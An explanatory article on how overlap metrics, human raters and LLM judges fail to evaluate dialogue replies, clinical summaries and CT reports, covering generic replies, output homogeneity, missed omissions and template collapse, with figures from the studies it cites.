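Better settings generally got higher scores here on the text-overlap metric METEOR. Khayrallah and Sedoc chose the best settings by METEOR, which rose from 12.7 to 17.8 out of 100. Across all the settings they tried, METEOR had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the share of messages for which the model ranked the reference higher. The correlation was only 0.6 among the 20 best models, so METEOR was more useful for identifying bad settings than for choosing among good ones.

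### What the metrics measure in dialogue

Good replies to the same message can have nothing in common. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a friend who suggests going to the movies. In the reference reply, the other person declines and proposes something more active, while in the candidate reply they agree and mention a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the candidate gets a BLEU score of zero.

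The researchers compared metrics with human ratings on casual Twitter conversations and technical help dialogues about Ubuntu. They took 20 conversations from each collection and gathered five replies to each: a random line, two replies retrieved from existing conversations by different systems, one generated by a neural network, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the ratings from the 23 who agreed reasonably well with the others.

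The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings. BLEU-2 counts sequences of up to two words. The three embedding metrics use a fixed vector for each word. The first averages the vectors in each reply, the second pairs each word with its closest match in the other reply, and the third keeps the most extreme value in each dimension, which reduces the influence of common words.

| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
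|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.358 | 0.038 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.342 | 0.122 |
| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.063 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.124 | 0.054 |
| Embedding average | 0.226 | −0.139 |
| Closest-match embeddings | 0.212 | 0.053 |
| Extreme-value embeddings | 0.210 | 0.092 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.948 | 0.955 |

No metric's correlation on Ubuntu is distinguishable from zero. BLEU-2 has the highest correlation on Twitter, but removing punctuation and common function words lowered it from 0.358 to 0.203, so the original score partly reflects trivial matches.

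In the study by Liu and colleagues, BLEU-4 gave almost every reply a score near zero, and only four scored above one billionth. Scores that low cannot give generic replies much of an advantage. They still correlated somewhat with the volunteers' ratings because of smoothing, which gives slight credit for shorter matches when no four-word sequence matches. One fairly generic reply, "makes sense. thanks!", got low scores from the metrics and high ratings from the volunteers. But the volunteers judged whether a reply was appropriate, and Liu and colleagues deliberately did not ask them whether it was informative. Their study shows that the metrics are unreliable for dialogue, but it did not directly test whether they favor generic replies.

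BEGIN, a benchmark for chatbots that must base their replies on a given text, has a separate category for generic replies, which are vague enough to fit many conversations. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, collected about 12,000 replies from four systems. Annotators found that 23.5% were fully supported by the text, 70.1% contained unsupported information, and 6.4% were generic. The researchers separated generic replies from unsupported ones because admitting ignorance is usually better than making something up.

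BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and several other metrics wrongly gave generic replies a lower median score than unsupported ones. In one unsupported reply, a chatbot claimed that Ringo Starr had created Pokémon. The source text mentions both, but it says that Starr narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*. The matching names raise the reply's score on a text-overlap metric, whereas "I don't know about that" matches almost nothing. The result from Dziri and colleagues shows that a low score for a generic reply can be a mistake, but they compared replies with the source text, so it does not show how the metrics would behave with a reference reply.

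### One reply for a whole test set

Text-overlap metrics can still reward a fixed reply if its wording is common enough. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched the training data for the sentence that scored highest on BLEU when used as the output for every test item. For DailyDialog, with five references per message, that sentence was "Where do you want to go?"

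| | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where do you want to go?" for every message | 3.8 | 10.9 | 24.3 |
| Standard neural network | 4.5 | 9.7 | 29.3 |
| Best system in the comparison | 6.2 | 11.1 | 32.9 |

The fixed question beat the standard network on METEOR and nearly matched the best system. The winning sentences almost never appeared whole in the references, unlike the stock sentences of the normal chest X-ray report. Their scores came from shared fragments such as "do you want to". The researchers also gave these sentences an advantage by using the test references to choose them, which a developer should not do.

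On a set of short videos with up to 41 reference captions each, the caption "A man is playing", used for every video, scored 30.6 on BLEU, compared with 47.9 for the best model. More references give a common phrase more chances to match. The gap was proportionally wider on CIDEr-D, where the generic caption scored 0.15 and the best model 0.78.

Caglayan and colleagues also tested how much rare words affect metric scores. They took one set of human captions for a collection of photographs, replaced selected words with a marker for an unknown word, and scored the result against four other sets of human captions. Replacing every word that occurred fewer than 30 times in the training data lowered BLEU only from 19.96 to 19.80. Replacing every "a" lowered it to 9.20, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered it to 13.63. BLEU therefore penalized the loss of an article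 more than the loss of content words. BERTScore fell from 0.551 to 0.480 without "a" and to 0.413 without the content words, but replacing the rare words lowered it only to 0.543.

### Human raters and typical text

Newer chat models have a related problem. They can tell the same joke every time someone asks for one about coffee. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to human raters. After a base model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to produce replies that raters prefer. If raters favor familiar text, the model learns to favor it too.

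To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more typical reply more helpful. Their model of the rating, or reward, of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

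Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a base model, and ε is noise. A positive α means raters give extra credit for typical text. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. These raters in effect add a measure of how common a reply is, of the kind that Li and colleagues subtracted.

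Training on such ratings makes common replies more common still. In theory, the ideal result of the training is:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model tells them 60% and 40% of the time. With γ = 5, the trained model tells them 88% and 12% of the time. A slight preference among raters for the familiar joke is enough to cause this shift, because training amplifies it.

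The ratings do not prove that familiarity caused the preference, because two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The researchers also estimated α from the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so the estimate does not directly predict how much variety a model will lose.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several replies with a probability for each, and reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with a direct request. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Asking for several answers may therefore matter more than asking for probabilities.

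Raters' taste is only one possible cause of lost variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can also be more varied than the text it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

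### How similar are chat models' replies?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity by the cosine between embeddings of whole replies. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82, while replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

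They also asked whether automatic scorers, including the reward models used in training, score different good answers fairly. With 25 human ratings per reply, they found that the automatic scores agreed less with the human ratings when the replies were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Some of that drop would occur with any scorer, because replies of similar quality leave little difference to predict. The result does not show that the scorers gave higher scores to the more common reply.

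In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to the comparison with unrelated requests because two replies to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. They measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so the models' replies were still more alike than replies with different ideas would be.

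In their reply, Schaeffer and colleagues also revised the study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They labeled 2,150 of the model responses from the original study and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Most of the responses therefore shared one idea, with many rarer ones alongside it. In tests on 12 topics, the strongest rewordings of the prompt reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

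Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

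## Missing facts in clinical summaries

Checking a report generated from an image takes someone who can read the image. A summary of a consultation or hospital stay is generated from text, so a checker can compare it with that source text as well as with a reference. The checker can look for each of the summary's statements in the source to find unsupported ones, often called hallucinations, which contradict the source or don't appear in it, and can look for the source's facts in the summary to find omissions.

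Omissions are harder to check for because a summary should leave out most of its source, so a missing fact counts as an omission only if it belonged in the summary. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods for medical summaries, defines an omission as missing information that a medical professional would have included.

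### A missing drug allergy

Suppose a doctor writes this discharge note: "Admitted with pneumonia. Treated with intravenous levofloxacin because of penicillin allergy. Fever resolved on day two. Slept well last night. Discharged home on oral levofloxacin for five days. See family doctor in one week." Three systems summarize the same stay, and each reproduces the 34-word note with one change.

| Change to the note | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
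|---|---|
| Leaves out "Slept well last night" | 0.94 |
| Leaves out "because of penicillin allergy" | 0.94 |
| Replaces "because of penicillin allergy" with "No penicillin allergy" | 0.96 |

If a summary omits the patient's penicillin allergy, another doctor might prescribe penicillin for the next infection. Omitting the sentence about sleep matters little, but both omissions get the same score because each removes four words. The summary that denies the allergy scores highest because it keeps two of the four words about the allergy.

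ROUGE-L falls below 1 when a fact is missing, so it detects the omission in this example, but its score does not reflect how serious the consequences are. Studies of summaries often report how well a metric agrees with clinicians as a single figure, which can hide the difference between detecting omissions and accounting for their consequences.

### How often summaries omit facts

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied 450 consultation notes that GPT-4 wrote in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. Each experiment used 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

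| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The hallucination rate is a share of note sentences and the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, so the two are not directly comparable. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

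The researchers, who were developing prompts for their own product, could reduce omissions by asking for specific facts. One revised prompt told the model to include all important negative findings and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, although other parts of the prompt had also changed. In another experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note, which resulted in 47 major omissions.

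Other studies also found more omissions than hallucinations, but the omissions were not always more serious. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), reviewers found omissions in 18% of 356 notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. They rated the omissions as potentially serious in seven notes and the hallucinations in nine. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025) reports that omissions made up 76.3% of errors in simulated visits with five commercial products. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern at a Japanese hospital, with 19 hallucinations and only one omission, although that omission was major.

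Few researchers examine such consequences. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed risks to patient safety.

### Training a summarizer on overlap or on facts

Radiologists usually end a report with an "impression", a short summary of the findings. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to write impressions from the findings section. Overlap scores often fail to penalize factual errors. In one of the paper's examples, a summary that wrongly denied a pneumothorax scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L, while a correct one scored 0.44.

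To measure correctness, the researchers compared the CheXpert labels of the generated impression with those of the radiologist's impression. They then continued training the network by reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L, the share of matching labels, or both as the reward. They used about 131,000 reports from Stanford and 140,000 from Rhode Island Hospital. Factual F1 in the table is a macro-average over the medical conditions, and all scores are out of 100.

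| Reward | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Matching labels | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Rewarding matching labels improved factual F1 the most, but rewarding ROUGE-L alone produced 7.3 of the 10 points gained at Stanford, which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that the findings section already states whether an abnormality is present, and overlap scores favor the normal sentence when that is uncertain.

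Before reinforcement learning, the network used the stock phrase "no significant interval change" in 34% of its Stanford impressions, compared with 17% of the radiologists'. Training on both rewards reduced the network's figure to 24%. Two radiologists compared impressions for 50 Stanford reports. They judged impressions from the network trained on both rewards more correct and complete than the original network's in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%, with the rest tied.

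The label reward detects omissions for only a few conditions, and it penalizes missing a condition as much as falsely reporting it. It also compares the generated impression with the radiologist's, so it cannot count a fact as omitted if the radiologist left it out too.

### When overlap scores track clinicians' error counts

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022) provides some of the best evidence for text-overlap metrics. Five clinicians listened to 57 mock consultations and reviewed five notes for each, four written by neural networks and one by the consulting doctor. The clinicians corrected every note and listed its incorrect statements and omissions. They found an average of 6.6 omissions per generated note and 3.9 per doctor's note.

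The researchers then compared these counts with automatic scores. The table shows rank correlations, averaged over three kinds of reference. A higher correlation means that notes with better scores tended more strongly to have fewer errors. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The last metric is an F1 score calculated from the medical concepts extracted from both texts.

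| | Omissions | Incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.685 | 0.447 |
| METEOR | 0.668 | 0.429 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.660 | 0.374 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.306 | 0.607 |
| BERTScore | 0.645 | 0.530 |
| Edit distance | 0.531 | 0.566 |
| Medical concepts | 0.449 | 0.447 |

BLEU tracked omissions better than the metric based on medical concepts did. As its formula suggests, ROUGE-L recall tracked omissions and ROUGE-L precision tracked incorrect statements. The F1 score combines recall and precision, so a developer who reports only F1 can't distinguish omissions from incorrect statements.

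However, the choice of references probably inflates these correlations. One reference was the generated note after a clinician had corrected it. The two versions differ only where the clinician made a change, so almost any measure of difference will track the number of errors. Another reference was the consulting doctor's note, which was also one of the five notes under review, so it matched itself perfectly.

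The published correlations between metrics and omissions combine all the reference notes, but correlations with the time clinicians spent correcting each note are reported for each type of reference. BLEU's correlation with correction time was 0.642 when the reference was the corrected note, 0.382 when it was the consulting doctor's note, and 0.098 when it was the notes reviewing clinicians had taken while listening. The reviewing clinicians' notes were lists of key points rather than finished records, which also lowers their overlap with a generated note. A developer testing a new system has no corrected copy of each output, so the two lower figures are more realistic.

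The clinicians also marked errors as critical if they could lead to legal liability, but the researchers compared the metrics only with plain error counts. They therefore tested whether the metrics detect errors, not whether they give critical errors more weight. The counts themselves were uncertain, since agreement on the number of omissions was 0.374 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This was partly because some clinicians expected thorough notes and others only the most important facts.

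### Weighing a fact by its effect on the diagnosis

MED-OMIT weighs omissions explicitly. It needs no reference summary and instead uses a language model to compare a summary with the conversation between patient and doctor. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, designed it for the part of a consultation note that records the patient's symptoms and history. The language model performs four steps:

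1. It lists the facts in the conversation and marks those that the summary omits, even in part.
2. It lists up to ten possible diagnoses.
3. It rates each fact's importance to those diagnoses as critical (1), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
4. It groups the facts that support or refute each diagnosis for the same underlying reason.

The grouping protects facts that have no substitute. If fever, headache and chills all suggest inflammation, a summary that omits one of them still contains the other two. In a group of three, each fact therefore gets a uniqueness score of 1/3, while a fact alone in its group gets 1. The penalty for each omitted fact *f* is its importance $i_f$ or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger, and the summary's total is the sum:

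$$\text{total} = \sum_{f\,\in\,\text{omitted}} \max\left(i_f,\; \frac{1}{|S_1|},\ldots,\frac{1}{|S_k|}\right)$$

Here $|S_1|$ to $|S_k|$ are the sizes of the groups that contain the fact. Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a patient who ate iceberg lettuce. This normally matters little, but it may be the only fact that points to infection with *Listeria*, a bacterium that can contaminate food. The fact then gets the full penalty of 1, the same as a critical symptom can get, even if *Listeria* is an unlikely diagnosis.

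Three doctors reviewed 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with MED-OMIT on whether the summary omitted a fact in 80% of cases and on the fact's importance in 89.3%. The second figure is probably inflated, because the doctors saw MED-OMIT's importance rating, but not its answer on omission, before giving their own.

MED-OMIT also measures only how much a missing fact matters for diagnosis. A penicillin allergy rarely helps to identify a disease, so the method could give it a weight of 0.1, even though the allergy determines which antibiotics are safe. A metric for discharge notes would also have to measure how each fact affects treatment.

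Schumacher and colleagues found much weaker support for overlap scores than Moramarco and colleagues had. GPT-3.5 summaries with better scores tended to have slightly fewer omissions, with a rank correlation of −0.244 for ROUGE and −0.338 for BERTScore. For GPT-4 summaries, the correlations were −0.046 and −0.130, neither distinguishable from zero.

Differences in the reference notes may explain part of the contrast. Moramarco and colleagues included corrected copies of the generated notes among their references, while Schumacher and colleagues used independent notes whose writers had access to the whole consultation. GPT-4 was given only the part before the diagnosis, so its summaries could not include some of the reference content. The omission counts also came from MED-OMIT rather than from doctors. Still, the result fits the view in Croxford and colleagues' review that overlap scores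 may suffice when a summary copies sentences from its source but not when it rewrites them.

### Asking a language model to judge the summary

Developers increasingly ask a language model to grade summaries directly. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave several models the patient's notes, a summary, and a scoring guide that clinicians also used. The guide has nine criteria, including "Accurate", for hallucinations, and "Thorough", for omissions. The best model was OpenAI's o3-mini, whose scores had an agreement of 0.818 with the median scores of seven clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a clinician.

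This agreement covers the whole scoring guide, including criteria such as organization and brevity, so a judge can reach it without reliably detecting that a summary omits an allergy.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLM judges detect missing facts and other errors in consultation notes. The researchers, who work for a company that evaluates AI output, built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. They then tested eight versions of a judge that reads the transcript and the whole note and gives a verdict or a score.

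When the error was an addition or alteration, the eight versions of the judge preferred the complete note to the flawed copy in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When a fact was missing, they preferred the complete note in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that an added error gives the model text to check, while an omission doesn't.

The researchers therefore replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. One version does this in separate calls to the model, and another does it in a single prompt. The table shows how often each method flagged a note with an omission and how often it wrongly flagged a complete one.

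| | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall judge with at most 10% false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact check, separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact-by-fact check, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method missed most omissions. Both methods failed when the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere, such as when an allergy was missing from the allergy list but appeared in the explanation of an antibiotic. The overall judges also answered without reasoning first, so these figures may understate what a newer model can do with more time. A second model family detected about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms, although it too was much better at detecting additions and alterations.

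Checking for named facts also worked in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2026), where a panel of language models agreed closely with physicians on which facts a summary contained. Asgari and colleagues found the opposite when they had GPT-4 list facts before writing a note. Listing facts may help a model check a text without helping it write one.

Judging how serious each omission was required a written standard. When Fox and colleagues asked two advanced models how important various facts were, the models' agreement was only 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written definitions of each severity level, agreement reached 0.662, but this test used a different pair of models and more facts, so the comparison is imperfect.

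### Omissions in the reference

Fox and colleagues also compared reference notes with their transcripts in two public collections: PriMock57, which Moramarco and colleagues had used, and ACI-Bench, which Schumacher and colleagues had used. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Missing facts were the most common kind. This standard is strict, since a doctor may reasonably leave out much of a conversation. But if a reference note omits the patient's allergy, a metric that relies on that note will reward a summary for omitting it too.

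A companion study of three commercial products found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The most common failures were missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication.

### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses doctors' own summaries to estimate which facts matter, instead of asking a language model to judge. For 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital stays, a language model labeled whether the doctor's summary of the stay reflected each sentence's content. A smaller network then learned to predict that label from the notes alone. For a new patient, the network selects the 100 sentences that a doctor would most probably have included, and a language model checks which of them the generated summary leaves out.

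Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one doctor confirmed 56% of the candidates as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 28%. When a language model rated the importance of every sentence instead, the figures were 33% and 7%.

The network separates importance from coverage, but it measures importance by how likely a doctor is to mention a fact, which can differ from the harm of leaving the fact out. Lin and colleagues trained the network on the narrative section of discharge summaries, so an allergy that doctors usually record in another section could rank low, as could a fact that past doctors often overlooked.

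The review also covered only the candidates that the system flagged. To learn how many omissions the system missed, the doctors would have had to read about 580 sentences for each stay.

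## CT report models that repeat normal templates

Some models that write CT reports give many different patients nearly the same generic report without being told to. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) call this tendency template collapse. Researchers did nearly the same thing deliberately in the chest X-ray experiments, where they assembled a normal report and submitted it for every patient to test the metrics.

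A CT scan consists of hundreds of cross-sectional images, so a small abnormality occupies little of the data. The researchers used CT-RATE, a public collection of 25,678 chest CT studies with radiologists' reports. They tested four existing models, each of which combines an image encoder with a language model that writes the report. The classifier RadBERT then identified which of 18 findings each report described as present. The table also includes the researchers' own system, CLarGen. The last column gives the share of the 1,564 test scans that received each system's most frequent report.

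| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Macro-F1 | Most frequent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.277 | 0.382 | 0.189 | 28.9% |
| Reg2Rg | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.3% |
| SAMF | 0.269 | 0.388 | 0.097 | 20.8% |
| HULU-Med | 0.239 | 0.340 | 0.194 | 0.7% |
| CLarGen | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.486 | 1.8% |
| Radiologists | – | – | – | 0.8% |

CT-CHAT generated the same report for 452 scans. The report describes open airways and a normal-sized heart with no fluid around it. Its opening sentences match the radiologists' most common report almost word for word, but the radiologists used that report for only 13 scans. SAMF generated about 19 different reports, and six of them covered 80% of the scans.

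A macro-F1 below 0.20 is very low. The radiologists' reports contain an average of 3.43 of the 18 findings, or 19%. A model that reported all 18 findings for every patient would have a recall of 1 and its precision would average 0.19, giving a macro-F1 of about 0.3. All four existing models scored below that, mainly because they left out many findings, although CT-CHAT also reports some that are absent.

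The low scores do not depend on using RadBERT to extract the findings. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used three language models instead, CT-CHAT's macro-F1 stayed between 0.172 and 0.222, while CLarGen's was between 0.495 and 0.509.

### Measuring template collapse

Counting identical reports would clear Reg2Rg and HULU-Med, since more than 95% of their reports are unique. The researchers therefore used several other measures.

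Prevalence-stratified recall shows whether a model loses rare findings more often than common ones. The researchers ranked the 18 findings by how many test scans showed them, then averaged recall separately over the rarest quarter and the most common quarter.

Effective vocabulary measures how evenly a model uses its phrases. If $q_k$ is the share of n-gram *k* among all the n-grams in a model's reports, then:

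$$H_n = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k, \qquad \text{effective vocabulary} = 2^{H_n}$$

$H_n$ is the entropy of the distribution. Four word pairs that each make up a quarter of the text have an entropy of 2 and an effective vocabulary of 4. If one pair makes up 97% and the other three 1% each, the effective vocabulary falls to 1.2. The ratio of distinct word pairs that Li and colleagues used for chatbots would not change, because the text still contains four different pairs.

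The last measure, normal bias similarity, concerns meaning. The researchers took the radiologists' reports on scans with none of the 18 findings, converted each into an embedding φ, and averaged the results into one vector $\bar{e}$. The score of a generated report *r* is its cosine similarity to that average:

$$\text{NBS}(r) = \cos\left(\phi(r),\, \bar{e}\right)$$

| | Recall, rarest quarter | Recall, most common quarter | Effective number of word pairs | Similarity to normal reports |
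|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.035 | 0.207 | 392 | 0.877 |
| Reg2Rg | 0.088 | 0.195 | 528 | 0.923 |
| SAMF | 0.000 | 0.187 | 271 | 0.918 |
| HULU-Med | 0.058 | 0.300 | 1,393 | 0.845 |
| CLarGen | 0.628 | 0.622 | 1,826 | 0.730 |

The radiologists' reports have 2,402 effective word pairs. Reg2Rg almost never repeats a whole report, but its reports are the closest to the normal average, so it mostly rewords the same normal content. HULU-Med has a fairly varied vocabulary but still misses 94% of the rarest findings, so varied text is not evidence that a model has described the patient.

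Some models omitted certain findings almost entirely. CT-CHAT mentioned fluid around the heart for one of the 112 test scans that showed it, and Reg2Rg and SAMF mentioned it for none. HULU-Med reported an enlarged heart for one of the 164 scans that showed it. The existing models also missed at least 70% of the most common findings, so the problem isn't limited to rare ones.

"Rare" is relative in this study, because even the six rarest findings each occurred in 7% to 11% of the test scans. The study does not cover conditions that affect one patient in a thousand. Also, no similarity score has been published for the radiologists' reports as a whole. Many patients are healthy and should get a normal report, so a lower score is better only up to a point, which the study does not establish.

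### Detecting findings before writing

CLarGen separates the decision about what to report from the writing, in three stages.

The first stage detects the findings. A frozen image encoder called HLIP processes the scan, and a small trained network applies 18 learned queries to the output, one for each finding. Training gives rarer findings more weight and multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^2$, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A confident correct answer with *p* = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and a confident wrong answer with *p* = 0.1 keeps 81%, so the many easy negatives have little influence on training.

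The second stage retrieves five reports on other patients from the training set. Similarity between images alone tends to return reports with the wrong findings, so CLarGen also scores each report by its agreement with the detector. If $p_c$ is the detected probability of finding *c*, and $y_c$ is 1 when the report contains that finding and 0 otherwise, the agreement is:

$$s = \frac{\sum_c p_c\, y_c}{\sum_c p_c} - \frac{\sum_c (1-p_c)\, y_c}{\sum_c (1-p_c)}$$

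Suppose there are only three findings, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A report with the first two findings scores 0.94 − 0.36 = 0.58. A report with the first and third findings scores −0.09, and a normal report scores 0. CLarGen averages this score with the similarity between scan and report. As it selects the five reports, it favors those with detected findings that the earlier choices don't cover.

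In the third stage, MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, writes the report from the detected findings, the five retrieved reports, and patient details such as age and sex. The researchers did not train it on CT-RATE, so it could not learn the collection's normal template as a default. They instructed it to follow the detector and to use the retrieved reports for vocabulary and phrasing.

CLarGen's macro-F1 of 0.486 is two and a half times that of the best existing model. It also leads on CRG, a clinical score that accounts for how common each finding is. Its recall is about the same for rare and common findings. Yet it has the lowest BLEU score of the five systems, so ranking them by BLEU would put the best detector last.

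Across the five systems, BLEU and macro-F1 have a correlation of −0.85. This is weak evidence about metrics in general, because it depends mostly on CLarGen. Among the four existing models alone, the correlation is −0.22. The researchers' tests of different inputs to the language model are more informative, because they compare versions of a single system.

| Input to the language model | BLEU | Macro-F1 |
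|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.329 | 0.294 |
| Detected findings only | 0.002 | 0.408 |
| Retrieved reports only | 0.190 | 0.417 |
| Detected findings and retrieved reports | 0.210 | 0.497 |

The version that received only the image had the highest BLEU and the lowest macro-F1. It was also the only one whose language model the researchers had trained on CT-RATE reports, so it had learned the radiologists' phrasing. Without that training, the version that received only a list of findings scored almost zero on BLEU but conveyed more of the correct findings.

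### The cost of reporting more

CLarGen finds more abnormalities partly because it lists more of them, an average of 5.25 per report compared with the radiologists' 3.43. The published rates imply that about 2.3 of these are correct and 3.0 are unsupported, while 1.2 real findings are missing. The language model corrects few of the detector's mistakes and repeats 84% of the false positives, as its instructions require.

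Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained a version of the language model Llama to write reports directly from HLIP's output. Its reports averaged about 1.1 correct findings, 0.9 unsupported findings and 2.3 omissions, for a total of 3.2 errors compared with CLarGen's 4.2. But CLarGen does less harm if a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a tumor is easily that bad, but missing some of the 18 findings, such as calcium in an artery wall, may not be. Macro-F1 does not account for this difference in harm, and a radiologist who had to delete three unsupported findings from every draft might not find the drafts useful.

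The researchers also had a language model, Gemini 2.5, compare each generated report with the radiologist's and grade it from 0 to 10 on five criteria: factual accuracy, medical coherence, quality of the impression, radiology style and clinical safety. The existing models got high grades for style and much lower ones for accuracy, coherence and safety. CLarGen led on the clinical criteria and was competitive on style. A single overall grade could have hidden this gap, because high marks for style would have offset low marks for missing findings. Gemini had an easier task than the judges that Fox and colleagues tested on consultation notes, since the radiologist's report already listed what a complete report should contain.

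### What better image encoders changed

A model may omit a finding because its image encoder did not capture it or because its language model did not use what the encoder captured. To separate these explanations, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tried three encoders in three settings. The first setting was a simple classifier that predicts the findings directly from the encoder's output. The second was an end-to-end model built like CT-CHAT, in which a language model learns to write the report from that output. The third was CLarGen. The table shows macro-F1.

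| Setting | With CT-CLIP | With Curia | With HLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| End-to-end model | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| CLarGen | 0.342 | 0.431 | 0.486 |

Better encoders raised the classifier's score by a third but did not improve the end-to-end model's. A simple classifier could extract the information, but the end-to-end model did not include it in its reports. CLarGen scored 89% to 95% as high as the classifier.

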